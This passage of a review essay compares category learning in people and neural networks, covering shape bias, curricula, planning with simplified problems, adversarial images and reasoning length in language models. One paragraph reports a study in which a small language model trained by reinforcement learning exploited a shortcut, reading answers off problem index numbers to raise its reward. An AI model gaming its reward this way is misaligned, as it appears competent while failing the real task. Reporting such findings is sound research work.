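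Every category also had a second feature, which was different in each of four experiments. In one, objects of the same category had a patch of a particular colour in a particular place. In another, they all had a bar of one colour, such as red, that no object in the other categories had. One of the remaining experiments used the average size of the patches, and the other used a single colour covering the whole object.

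Each experiment had two versions, with 25 participants in each. In each of five rounds, participants saw 60 training pictures, one at a time for one second. After each picture, they chose a category and were then told the right answer. Every round ended with 40 test pictures without feedback, of the four kinds in the table. The last three columns show the expected score for a learner that has learned only the shape, only the other feature, or both. Random guessing would score 20%.

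| Test condition | What the picture contains | Learned shape | Learned the other feature | Learned both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Shape and other feature of the same category | high | high | high |
| Conflict | Shape of one category, other feature of another | high | low | medium |
| Shape | Shape only | high | low | high |
| Non-shape | Other feature only, with the bars scattered | low | high | high |

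Answers to conflict pictures count as correct if they match the shape. A learner that has learned nothing scores low in all four conditions, so this design avoids the weakness of the shape-bias ratio, which leaves out answers that match neither cue.

The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it on 2,000 of the new pictures until it stopped improving. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet50 without pretraining gave the same pattern of results.

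Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner with no prior preferences and perfect memory would do. It estimates how probable each value of a feature is within a category by counting:

$$P(\text{value } k\mid\text{category})=\frac{N_k+1}{\sum_v (N_v+1)}$$

*N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of training pictures of that category with value *k*, and the sum runs over all possible values. Suppose this learner has seen 60 pictures of one category, all with the same one of five shapes. It gives that shape a probability of 61/65, or 0.94, and each of the others 1/65. If whole-object colour was equally reliable, an ideal learner uses both features, so a picture with the shape of one category and the colour of another leaves it undecided, with a probability of about 0.49 for each.

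### People keep to shape

In the first version of each experiment, shape and the other feature each indicated the right category in every training picture. The network did well on test pictures with both features and on those with only the non-shape feature. On conflict pictures, it chose the shape's category no more often than chance. It beat chance on shape-only pictures in three of the four experiments, so it had learned something about shape, but it favoured the other feature.

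People averaged between 70% and 89% on pictures with both features. When the second feature was a patch, a bar's colour or patch size, they did about as well on conflict pictures, so they were following the shape. On pictures with only the second feature, they scored 20–24%, no better than guessing.

In the second version, only 80% of the training pictures had a shape that gave the category. In the other 20% the bars were scattered, so the shape was missing but never misleading. The other feature was present in every picture. An ideal learner would hardly change, because 48 examples of a shape are nearly as informative as 60. On a conflict picture it would still give the shape's category a probability of about 0.43. The network, however, now relied almost entirely on the non-shape feature, and its accuracy on shape-only pictures was close to chance in most of the experiments. People behaved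 as before, scoring 18–24% on the non-shape pictures in the same three experiments.

If the intended rule is the one that worked on every training picture, then people were the ones taking the shortcut here. Someone who went by shape and guessed when there was none would be right on 84% of the training pictures, so people had little reason to look for a better rule. Malhotra and colleagues tested people after every round and found nobody who switched from one feature to the other.

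Whole-object colour was the only feature that competed with shape. When both were fully reliable, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. This shift was in the sensible direction but small enough to be chance in groups of this size. The average scores resembled those of the ideal learner, which uses both features, although almost every individual used only one.

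### Features that people could not learn

People might ignore a patch or a bar because shape distracts them. Malhotra and colleagues tested this by removing the shape, leaving one non-shape feature as the only guide to the category. Forty new participants, ten for each feature, had 500 training trials.

| Only feature that gave the category | People's accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.67% |
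| Average size of the patches | 52.40% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.47% |
| Colour and place of one patch | 17.47% |

Participants given whole-object colour were 94.40% correct after 100 trials, while those given one bar or one patch were still guessing at the end. The network learned all four features and scored high on each.

A further experiment tested whether people had scored at chance because they never worked out which kind of feature mattered. The researchers told participants which it was, showed them two examples with it highlighted, displayed each picture for three seconds instead of one, and raised the pay. As before, people scored at chance for the bar and the patch, and above chance for patch size. The paper gives their training as six blocks of 50 trials in one place and ten in another, so they may have had less practice than the people who had to find the feature themselves.

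Poor eyesight or small screens do not explain the failures. In a pilot study, people who looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in a second picture typically missed by only a quarter of a patch's width. The pattern also held when people had more training and saw smaller pictures for a tenth of a second.

### Memory limits or a lifetime of shapes

Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the features people failed to learn require too much memory. To learn which bar colour belongs to a category, someone has to remember all five bar colours in one picture, compare them with the next picture of that category, and discard the ones that do not recur. A learner with perfect memory would need very few examples. The researchers used 20 colours, five of which marked the categories, so a picture contains on average 3.6 different irrelevant colours. Only about one of these is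 still a candidate after two pictures of the same category, and usually none after three. But the categories come in mixed order, so a person tracking all five has to keep up to 25 colours in mind, far more than visual short-term memory can hold.

A network does not have to remember individual pictures in this way, because each training step changes its weights slightly and the changes add up over thousands of pictures. Malhotra and colleagues point out that image networks can even learn to sort pictures of random noise into 1,000 arbitrary categories, which no person could do.

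The memory explanation accounts for the failures better than for the whole pattern of results. Patch size, like whole-object colour, requires remembering only one value per picture, yet people were much worse at learning it, perhaps because five average sizes are harder to tell apart than five colours. People could also have learned the bar colours with little memory by following one colour at a time. An irrelevant colour appears in about a quarter of the pictures, so it would usually turn up in two different categories, and could be ruled out, within about ten trials. Checking all 20 colours would take roughly 200 trials. Participants had at least 300, but they would have had to think of this method and remember which colours they had ruled out.

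The competing explanation is that adults have spent their lives in a world where shape usually tells them what a thing is, so they may look for shape first and give other features little attention. Malhotra and colleagues tried to test this by giving a network similar experience. They started from a ResNet50 trained on the repainted version of ImageNet, which makes networks favour shape on cue-conflict images, and then trained it on the new objects. It used shape more than the ordinary network did when both features were equally reliable, but when the other feature was more reliable, it relied on that feature instead. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers so that only the last could change, which means the earlier layers must still have carried information about patches and colours that the last layer could use.

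This is good evidence that a shape preference does not last in a network as it does in people, but weaker evidence about where the human preference comes from. Training on repainted images is a poor substitute for childhood experience, and Doshi and colleagues found that it did little to help networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. Experience may also work differently in people, by teaching them where to look. Ecological accounts of the mind take this view, and Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) built on it in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*. They had language models generate category-learning tasks that statistically resemble real-world ones, then derived artificial learners adapted to those tasks.

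Experience and memory may each explain part of the result. People failed on a single bar or patch even after being told what to look for, which is hard to explain as a preference for shape because there was no shape. Either experience or memory could explain why they chose shape over patch size, which some of them could learn when it was the only feature. The groups of ten were also small, and Malhotra and colleagues accept that people might switch to a better feature, such as patch size, with much more training.

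Networks do not always give up their earlier preferences so easily, or adapt better than people. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people a simple new task and trained language models further on the same examples. The people generalised well, but the models largely failed to, and they were influenced more than people by their prior expectations.

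### Why the network chose the other feature

Malhotra and colleagues write that the statistics of the training data drive a network's learning. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that networks can prefer a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. The two results are compatible, because the non-shape features may have been both easier to extract and better predictors.

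The version with equally reliable features gives the best evidence about ease of extraction. In the experiments on bar colour, patch size and whole-object colour, the ideal learner treated shape and the other feature as equally informative, but the network favoured the other feature each time, so reliability cannot explain its choice. The patch experiment is less useful here because a patch at one marked place also means that the other marked places are empty. The patch therefore carries more information than the shape, and even the ideal learner favoured it.

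When the researchers then made shape less reliable, the network relied more on the other feature, which shows that predictivity matters as well. But the network went much further than the ideal learner, which would still have used shape, so it was not simply tracking the statistics. Malhotra and colleagues did not run a condition that separates the two influences, in which shape would be the more reliable feature and the network could still use the colours. On Hermann and colleagues' account, the network might well have kept using the colours, in which case the network rather than the people would have been using the less reliable rule.

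The same reasoning applies to people. People and the network both learn the colour of a whole object easily. The network also easily learns the colour of a single bar, which is nearly impossible for people under these conditions. People easily learn the arrangement of the bars, which is harder for the network. The experiment without shape comes close to measuring availability for people, because it tests how well they learn each feature when no other feature competes with it.

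### Children learning names for new objects

Children bring less experience to such tasks than adults do. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught six new categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small convolutional network, ResNet-18. Each category had an invented name, such as "modi", and depended on the objects' size, shape or surface pattern.

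The children saw six pairs of objects per category, for six seconds each. The experimenter named one, three or six of the pairs, saying that both objects were modis or that only one was. For any other pairs she said only "Look at these!" Qiu and Leong also varied alignment. Contrasting objects in a high-alignment pair differed only in the relevant feature, while those in a low-alignment pair also differed in other features, which made the relevant one harder to pick out. Afterwards the children had to find the modis among 12 new objects, half of which belonged to the category.

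| Feature | Alignment | Children, one named pair | Children, six named pairs | Network, one named pair | Network, six named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Shape | low | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Pattern | low | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Size | high | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Size | low | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

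Children did well on shape and pattern and worst on size, while the network did best on size and worst on shape. With high alignment and one named pair, the children learned a shape category almost perfectly, while the network was near guessing. Low alignment lowered the children's accuracy by about 20 points overall, but its effect on shape alone was not statistically significant. Extra named pairs helped the network with pattern, and with shape only when alignment was high, but made no reliable difference to the children.

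Children may find size categories hard to learn because of what they expect nouns to mean. Their early nouns mostly name things of similar shape, so a child who hears "modi" has little reason to think it means "big one". Qiu and Leong suggest trying adjectives for the size and pattern categories. If that made size easy to learn, the difficulty would lie in children's expectations about nouns, not in seeing size. A convolutional network has no such expectations, and it can measure size by adding up how much of the picture the object fills.

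The exact figures are uncertain, partly because each cell of the table covers only about eight children. The paper describes a child's score as the number of category members found out of six, but scores the network on every picture, so a child who pointed at everything could have done well. Unlike the children, the network went through its examples 200 times and, for pairs without a name, received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. It would presumably have done worse on equal terms, so the comparison probably understates how much more a child learns from one example of a shape category. These differences don't as easily explain the opposite ordering of the features, since the researchers gave the network the same help for size as for shape.

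### Categories that depend on one feature or several

Psychologists studied which categories are hard to learn long before anyone compared people with image networks. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects, defined by three features with two values each, and sorted them into two categories in six ways. According to *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* (Hanson, Caglar and Hanson, 2018), people learned far more slowly as the rule became more complex, especially when they had to attend to two or more features together.

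A later form of the same contrast compares filtration with condensation. In a filtration task, one feature determines the category, so the learner can ignore the others. In a condensation task, the learner has to combine features. Hanson and colleagues tested both kinds of task with eight rectangles that differed in height and in the position of a line inside them. People learned the filtration rule faster, as they had in earlier experiments.

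In 1993 the psychologist John Kruschke reported that networks with a single hidden layer learned both tasks equally fast, and for decades researchers took this as evidence that such networks were poor models of human attention. Hanson and colleagues replicated this result. One likely reason is that each height and each line position had its own input unit. A weighted sum over both features is then hardly more difficult for the network than a weighted sum over one, whereas a person has to attend to a second feature on every trial.

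A deeper network did learn the filtration rule faster than the condensation rule, although it needed 2,000 rounds of training and the shallow one needed 50. Hanson and colleagues attribute this to the extra layers, which refine the features step by step. But the second hidden layer had only three units, and a layer that narrow may by itself make it harder to keep two features than one. The experiment did not vary depth and width separately.

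The researchers also used 20 computer-generated faces, built as variations on two originals. In the easier task, each category contained the variations on one original, and in the harder task, each category mixed the two. With these faces, even the shallow network learned the easier categories faster, as people did. The faces are a weaker test of attention, because those within a category resemble one another less in the harder task, which would slow any learner that relies on resemblance.

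### From constant answers to simple rules

The difficulty of a rule can also be measured without timing how long anyone takes to learn it. *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called sensitivity. An object's sensitivity is the number of its features that would each change its category if changed alone, and a rule's sensitivity is the average over all objects. A rule that gives every object the same answer has a sensitivity of 0, and a rule based on one feature has a sensitivity of 1. The rule "sort by wings, but reverse the answer for stripy bodies with short antennae" has an average of 2 over all eight objects, because wings always matter, the body matters only when the antennae are short, and the antennae matter only when the body is stripy.

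Rubruck and colleagues taught 87 people to sort pictures of bees with three such features, and trained small networks on the same categories. They inferred from each person's choices which rule that person was using at each point. The sensitivity of the rules rose during learning in both people and networks. The participants then sorted bees with one feature hidden. Among 20 people who had mastered a category in which any of the three features could have served as an initial simple rule, the more someone had relied on a feature while learning, the more they relied on it in this test. An early simple rule can therefore remain in use after a person has learned a better one.

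Learning may start with an even simpler strategy, which is to give the same answer for every input. The best such answer matches how common each label is. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that simple linear networks approach this answer first if they have bias terms, which are adjustable numbers added regardless of the input. Changing a bias term reduces the error quickly because it affects the answers to all the examples. Convolutional networks also approached the constant answer first, and could do so without bias terms when their training pictures resembled one another.

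The researchers then gave a version of the task to people, who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets. Some plants grew on many planets and others on few. Early in training, people wrongly picked the most widely shared plants more and more often, as the networks did. A learner that knew only how often each label occurred would make the same mistake. Rubruck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this happens in people because of how the mind is built or because the pictures resemble one another. People may also have been guessing, since choosing the most common label is sensible for someone who knows nothing yet.

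### A rule with two exceptions

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that people and networks learn in a similar order. In the experiment, 207 people sorted bugs with three features (wings, body pattern and antennae) into good and bad. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the remaining two were exceptions that had to be learned from the other features. This is type 5 in the 1961 classification. The part each feature played varied at random between participants.

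Each participant had 240 training trials with feedback, a quarter of them exceptions. The groups differed only in the order of the trials. In the simple-to-complex curriculum, exceptions rose from none of the first block of 48 trials to half of the last block. In the complex-to-simple curriculum, they fell from half to none. A third group saw the same proportion of exceptions throughout. The researchers also trained one small network for each participant on that participant's exact sequence of trials, which is known as yoking.

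Without a curriculum, people started with the simple rule. In the first block they classified only 44% of the exceptions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the simple rule misclassifies them. The yoked networks' average accuracy on exceptions also dipped to 44%, around trial 70. The table shows which strategy best described each learner in a final test without feedback. "Other" covers random answers, constant answers and rules based on the wrong feature. The networks' figures in that column are the remainder after the first two strategies.

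| Training order | Rule and exceptions: people | Rule and exceptions: networks | Rule only: people | Rule only: networks | Other: people | Other: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% | 12.5% | 29.2% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 12.5% |

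Training on the simple rule first helped both people and networks master the exceptions, and training on the exceptions first hurt both. Without a curriculum, the simple rule was a step toward the full one for some people. Those who used it in one block were more likely to have added the exceptions by the next (30.4%) than those who used some other strategy (11.5%). But after training in the complex-to-simple order, most people and most networks had learned only the simple rule.

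Part of this agreement comes from fitting. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise, which is random variation added to the network's hidden units, and kept the one whose learning curves came closest to the human ones. They also fitted a lapse rate ε, the share of trials on which the network answers at random whatever it has learned:

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

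Here *p* is the network's probability of the right answer and *p'* is the probability after lapses. The fitted lapse rate was 0.30, so a network that had learned a bug perfectly would be right only 85% of the time. Given these adjustments, the networks' near-human accuracy is unsurprising. The effect of learning order is better evidence, since the simple-to-complex curriculum improved accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations.

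The match also has limits. On average, the share of networks using a given strategy differed from the share of people by 9 points. The difference was 12 points when the researchers assigned networks to curricula at random, so matching the curriculum improved the agreement reliably but only a little. The networks benefited less from the good curriculum than people did, and they became slightly worse at the ordinary bugs, while people improved on them. An extra block of balanced training removed this decline, which suggests that the networks had given too much weight to the most recent trials.

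These results seem to contradict the experiments with coloured patches, in which people and networks learned different things. The inputs may explain the difference. The bug network received three numbers, each +1 or −1, instead of a picture, so every feature was equally easy to extract. For people, the random assignment of features evened out differences in difficulty on average. When no feature is easier to extract than the others, both people and networks begin with the single feature that predicts the category in most cases. In Malhotra and colleagues' objects, some features were much harder to extract than others, and these differences were not the same for people and networks. People and networks may therefore both prefer simple rules but choose different ones.

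### Unlearning a simple rule

Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit of the good curriculum by compression. A network that learns the simple rule first comes to represent the eight bugs almost entirely by the feature that matters for it. The information about the others fades from its hidden units, and since weak signals produce small corrections, it is slow to recover. They measured this with the participation ratio:

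$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how much the network's responses to the eight bugs vary along direction *i*. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over three, the ratio is 3.

If the explanation is right, a simple-to-complex curriculum should help most after training that has encouraged a simple rule. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first sorted a different set of bugs, either by a single feature or by an exclusive-or rule that combined two features. They then learned the rule with exceptions, with or without the curriculum. The researchers kept the network's learning rate and noise from the first experiment and refitted only the lapse rates, so this is a fairer test than the original match.

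In the networks, the participation ratio after the first task was 1.09 for the single-feature rule and 2.93 for the exclusive-or rule. The curriculum then improved accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points after the single-feature rule and 1.8 points after the exclusive-or rule. In people first trained on the single-feature rule, the share who had learned the rule and its exceptions by the last block rose from 41.7% to 78.8% with the curriculum. After exclusive-or training, it rose from 51.4% to 73.4%. The difference between these gains is significant (p = 0.012) but modest for so large a sample. In both people and networks, effects of an earlier task therefore carried over to a new one, unlike in the shape-trained ResNet50, which lost its shape preference when the data favoured another feature.

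The researchers could not observe people's representations directly, so they used reaction times. Without a curriculum, people took no longer on exceptions than on ordinary bugs in the first two blocks, as expected if they applied the same simple rule to everything. They were 7.8% slower on exceptions in the third block and 11.1% slower in the fourth. People who were using the rule with its exceptions slowed the most. The network has no equivalent slowdown, because it does the same arithmetic for every bug.

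## Experiments that change what a computation costs

People took longer over the exceptional bugs than over the ordinary ones, so the exceptions probably required more thought. Evidence about how much computation something takes is rarely that direct, because researchers mostly see only which feature a learner prefers. A learner may prefer a feature for other reasons. It may have found the feature useful before, as children find shape useful when most of the nouns they hear name things of similar shape. The test format may also favour the feature, as the silhouettes on the answer icons may have favoured shape in the cue-conflict experiment.

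Rewards can also lead a model to prefer a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a small language model trained on hard maths problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one version, each problem's index number was also its answer. The model's reward rose as it learned this shortcut, and it failed when the hint was missing or misleading. Reading off a number is surely easier than solving the problem, but the number was also always correct in training, so the experiment does not show whether ease or reliability led the model to use it.

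The resource-rational objective suggests a better test, in which researchers change one cost, keep the problems and the value of a right answer the same, and predict how behaviour will shift. A deadline, for example, should make people judge arguments by their plausibility more often if they do so because checking the logic takes time, but should make little difference if they do so only out of habit.

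### Less time and less memory

In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked participants to judge syllogisms either with no time limit or within ten seconds. The hurried group showed substantially more belief bias and made substantially fewer logically correct decisions. Random guessing would not explain the result. People who guess ignore both the logic and the believability of the conclusion, so guessing would have reduced belief bias.

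In a study published in 2006, Wim De Neys had participants remember a pattern of dots while they judged syllogisms, which left them less working memory for the argument. This lowered their accuracy when belief and logic conflicted, but not when both favoured the same answer. The problems without conflict are a useful control, because a general distraction should have lowered accuracy on both kinds. People with a larger working memory did better on the conflicting problems, but the extra load lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered everyone else's.

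Reducing the time and memory available to people had the same effect, as the effort explanation predicts. The evidence is weaker on what takes the effort. In 2017 Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer, under a deadline and a memory load, and then let them think again. Many of the immediate answers were already correct. So the logic of a short syllogism takes some people little effort, and the effort that the earlier experiments detected is an average over people who differ.

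### Planning with part of the problem

People can also save effort before they start to reason, by leaving out parts of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes in which participants moved a dot around blue obstacles to a goal. Every maze was new and fully visible, so participants could in principle have taken all the obstacles into account. Ho and colleagues proposed that people instead plan with a subset *c* of the obstacles, and that the value of a subset is

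$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here *π<sub>c</sub>* is the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, *U(π<sub>c</sub>)* is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles in the subset. The planner loses 1 point for each step toward the goal and 1 point for each obstacle it keeps in mind. It should keep an obstacle that blocks the direct route, because the plan would otherwise run into it, but leaving out one in a far corner saves a point without making the plan worse.

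Seven obstacles give 128 possible subsets. The researchers calculated the value of each subset and assumed that people choose better subsets more often. For each obstacle, they then added up the probabilities of the subsets that contain it to predict how much attention it gets.

In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted the ratings, including when the obstacles disappeared before the dot moved, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. People tended to remember these obstacles too.

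Two control groups helped separate the effects of planning from those of looking and moving. One group saw the same mazes for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along a route that an earlier participant had taken. The model still improved predictions of what planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, and the model predicted which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

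The researchers also compared their model with ten other explanations, such as distance from the route and standard AI search methods. For all nine measures of attention, removing their model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is strong evidence that people keep the parts of a problem that matter for the plan. However, Ho and colleagues assumed a penalty of 1 point per obstacle and never varied it, so their results don't show how time limits or the effort of computation change what people leave out. A memory load like De Neys's could test this, since people who also have to remember dots should plan with fewer obstacles.

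### Charging a network for complexity

In a network, the experimenter can set the price. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, did this with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. In ten choices, the player has to balance trying out both options against staying with the one that seems better. Binz and Endres trained networks on many such games, so that the networks learned a strategy for learning about new ones. The training maximised

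$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\left[\log p(y\mid X,\theta)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The first term measures how well a network with parameters *θ* predicts the payoffs *y* from the game's history *X*. The second measures how far the parameters have moved from a starting assumption that favours very simple functions, which also measures how much information it takes to store them. The number *β* sets how much weight the second term gets.

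When the penalty on computation was high, the networks mostly chose the option that had looked better so far. As the penalty fell, they explored in more sophisticated ways and earned more. Binz and Endres compared these networks with 44 people who each played 20 games. As a group, the penalized networks explained the choices of 42 people better than the rule of taking the better-looking option. Different people resembled networks with different penalties, and 20 of the 44 were closest to the networks with the second-lowest penalty.

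The family also fitted the whole group better than Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that chooses more randomly when it knows less about the options. This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because each person could match a different setting, whereas Thompson sampling had to fit everyone. Still, unlike the maze study, the experiment varies one cost and produces a range of strategies, some close to what people do.

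Binz and Endres point out that training with *N* data points and a storage penalty of *β* is equivalent to training with *N/β* data points and a penalty of 1. A network that has seen 8,192 data points at a penalty of 2 should therefore learn the same strategy as one that has seen 4,096 at a penalty of 1. An observer who sees only the strategy cannot tell an experienced learner with little storage from an inexperienced learner with plenty. The same uncertainty affects the experiment with coloured patches, where either limited memory or past experience could explain why people followed shape.

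*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) recommends this approach more generally. Experimenters can easily change the complexity of a network that has learned how to learn, so such networks can serve as models of people with different limits. Showing that a given person has a particular limit still requires separate evidence, such as a memory test.

### Giving people and networks the same limits

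People and networks are also hard to compare because they usually work under different limits. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. People with unlimited time to look at such an image generally still see the original object, which seems to show that networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people.

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues limited the time people had to process an image. They first gave each of a group of image networks an initial stage that imitates the eye's poorer resolution away from the centre of gaze, then altered images in ways that fooled the whole group. People saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals.

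The alterations might simply have made the pictures harder to see. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of change the same, and people made fewer mistakes. When a picture showed neither of the two options, the alterations made people more likely to choose the option that the pattern was designed to suggest. So some of the patterns that mislead networks also influence people, at least when they see a picture only briefly. The researchers thought that a brief view might make human vision more like an ordinary image network, because it leaves little time for signals to travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

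The psychologist Chaz Firestone drew a general lesson from experiments like this in a 2020 article. He borrowed the distinction linguists make between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A person who makes a slip of the tongue still knows the grammar. Similarly, a network might fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test places a demand on it that people don't face. Firestone recommended giving people the machine's limits, giving machines human limits, or giving each a different but equivalent task.

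Another way to equalise conditions is to limit people to the same answers as the network. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people adversarial images and asked them to choose from the labels available to the network. People often picked the label that the network had given. They would probably not have thought of it themselves, but they could see why a network restricted to those labels might choose it.

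Equal limits make a comparison between people and networks fairer, but they also change what it measures. If people use outlines because they normally have time to take in a whole object, showing them a picture for less than a tenth of a second removes part of what the experimenter wants to explain. Experimenters also cannot equalise everything, since someone who sees a picture for a few milliseconds still has decades of experience with cats. The adversarial experiment is therefore best read as showing only that time affects whether these patterns influence people, and so that the difference between people and networks on such images comes at least partly from how long each can process a picture.

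### Starting with poor eyesight

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images degraded to mimic the development of human vision. Newborns have blurred vision, weak colour perception and little sensitivity to low contrast, and these abilities mature at different speeds. The researchers collected measurements of all three from birth to the age of 25 and fitted a curve to each. They used the curves to degrade the training images, which were blurred and pale at first and sharp by the end. They always tested the networks on sharp images.

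For contrast, they split each image into patterns of coarser and finer detail and deleted those whose signal fell below a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

*P*<sub>max</sub> is the strength of the strongest pattern, and *C<sub>t</sub>* is the contrast sensitivity at an age of *t* months on a scale from 0 to 1. *β* sets how severe the limit is, and *λ* sets how fast it relaxes. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in Binz and Endres's training.) If *β* is 0.0001 and sensitivity is zero, the image loses every pattern weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest. Weak patterns are mostly surface texture, while strong coarse ones carry the overall structure of objects.

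A ResNet-50 trained on sharp images from ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. One version of the developmental training raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.03%. A second version raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and a third, tuned for shape, reached a shape bias of 0.90. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. The training also made eight other network designs more shape-biased.

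Lu and colleagues then trained networks in which only some of the three abilities developed. Blur alone, which earlier researchers had mostly used, gave a shape bias of 0.41, and blur with colour gave 0.44. Contrast alone gave 0.73, and all three together gave 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that a network saw the same kinds of degraded images in random order, it chose shape less often and texture more often than with the natural order.

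A plausible explanation is that texture was hard or impossible to extract from the early images, so the network learned to use outlines. When the detail returned, the network already had a rule that worked, as in theories in which learning one feature early hinders learning a later one. By contrast, the network that Malhotra and colleagues trained on repainted pictures lost its shape preference when new data favoured another feature. Lu and colleagues did not test how their networks would respond to such data.

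There are three reasons to be careful with the numbers. Degrading the images changed both how easy texture was to extract and how well it predicted the label, so the experiment did not test ease of extraction alone. The researchers also picked the three versions by comparing shape bias and accuracy across many settings, although they did so on a smaller data set and then used the same settings on others. Finally, shape bias leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture.

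A second test, which helps with the last problem, uses pictures of scenes whose contents are arranged to form a large hidden shape that people see easily. The standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.71% of the pictures, a network trained on repainted images in 14.32%, and the developmental version tuned for shape in 36.21%. Developmental training therefore improved the use of arrangement, while training on repainted images barely did so in this test or with the visual anagrams.

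The experiment is weaker as an explanation of human development. Lu and colleagues say that their images do not reproduce what infants perceive. They compare the network's strong shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months with the shape bias that children have by about two. But the children's bias is in how they name objects, not in how they recognise objects from conflicting cues. The simulated age also depends on how many months of life the researchers assign to each pass through the data. The results do support the idea that poor early vision can push a learner toward shape, even when it later sees every detail.

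### Longer reasoning in language models

Unlike an ordinary image network, a language model can use more computation on a hard problem, so researchers can vary the amount. If models use shortcuts to save computation, allowing them more should reduce the shortcuts, as extra time reduces belief bias in people. The scores in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* are not enough to test this prediction, because the models differ in much more than how long they reason.

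In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a puzzle. Each trial lists the values of several variables, all 0 or 1, and an outcome. Only two of the variables determine the outcome, by a rule the model knows, and the model has to find out which two. One strategy is to check each pair of variables against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials one by one and cross out every pair that a trial rules out.

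How much crossing out pairs helps depends on the rule. Suppose there are 16 variables, which make 120 pairs, and that in the first trial 8 of the variables are 1 and the outcome is 1. If the rule is "both must be 1", only the 28 pairs made from those 8 variables remain. If the rule is "exactly one must be 1", 64 pairs remain, so crossing out narrows the list more slowly and the solver has to keep a long list.

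With very few variables, the models mostly checked pair by pair. As the number of variables grew, they increasingly crossed out pairs instead, though much less for "exactly one" rules, where the Qwen models almost never did. Models that had to answer at once failed almost immediately as the puzzles grew, while reasoning models stayed close to perfect. According to Hu and colleagues, nothing in the training rewarded saving computation, so they conclude that economical reasoning can emerge by itself.

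The evidence is stronger for the first half of that result than for the second. Clearly, writing down the steps helps on puzzles that take many steps. But the researchers did not vary the effort each step required, so the switch in strategy may reflect methods the models had learned from text rather than any saving of effort. Another language model identified the strategies, with 86% accuracy on a sample checked by people. Puzzle size explained only a modest part of the variation between strategies.

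Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, changed the amount of reasoning directly and measured the effect on six human biases. He used 30 descriptions of business decisions, each in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number mentioned beforehand or wording in terms of gains or losses. The models chose an option on a numbered scale, and the bias score was

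$$s=k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where *μ<sub>T</sub>* and *μ<sub>C</sub>* are the average choices with and without the irrelevant detail, *n* is the number of options, and *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If the average choice on an 11-point scale moves from 4 to 6 in the direction that people would move, the score is 0.2.

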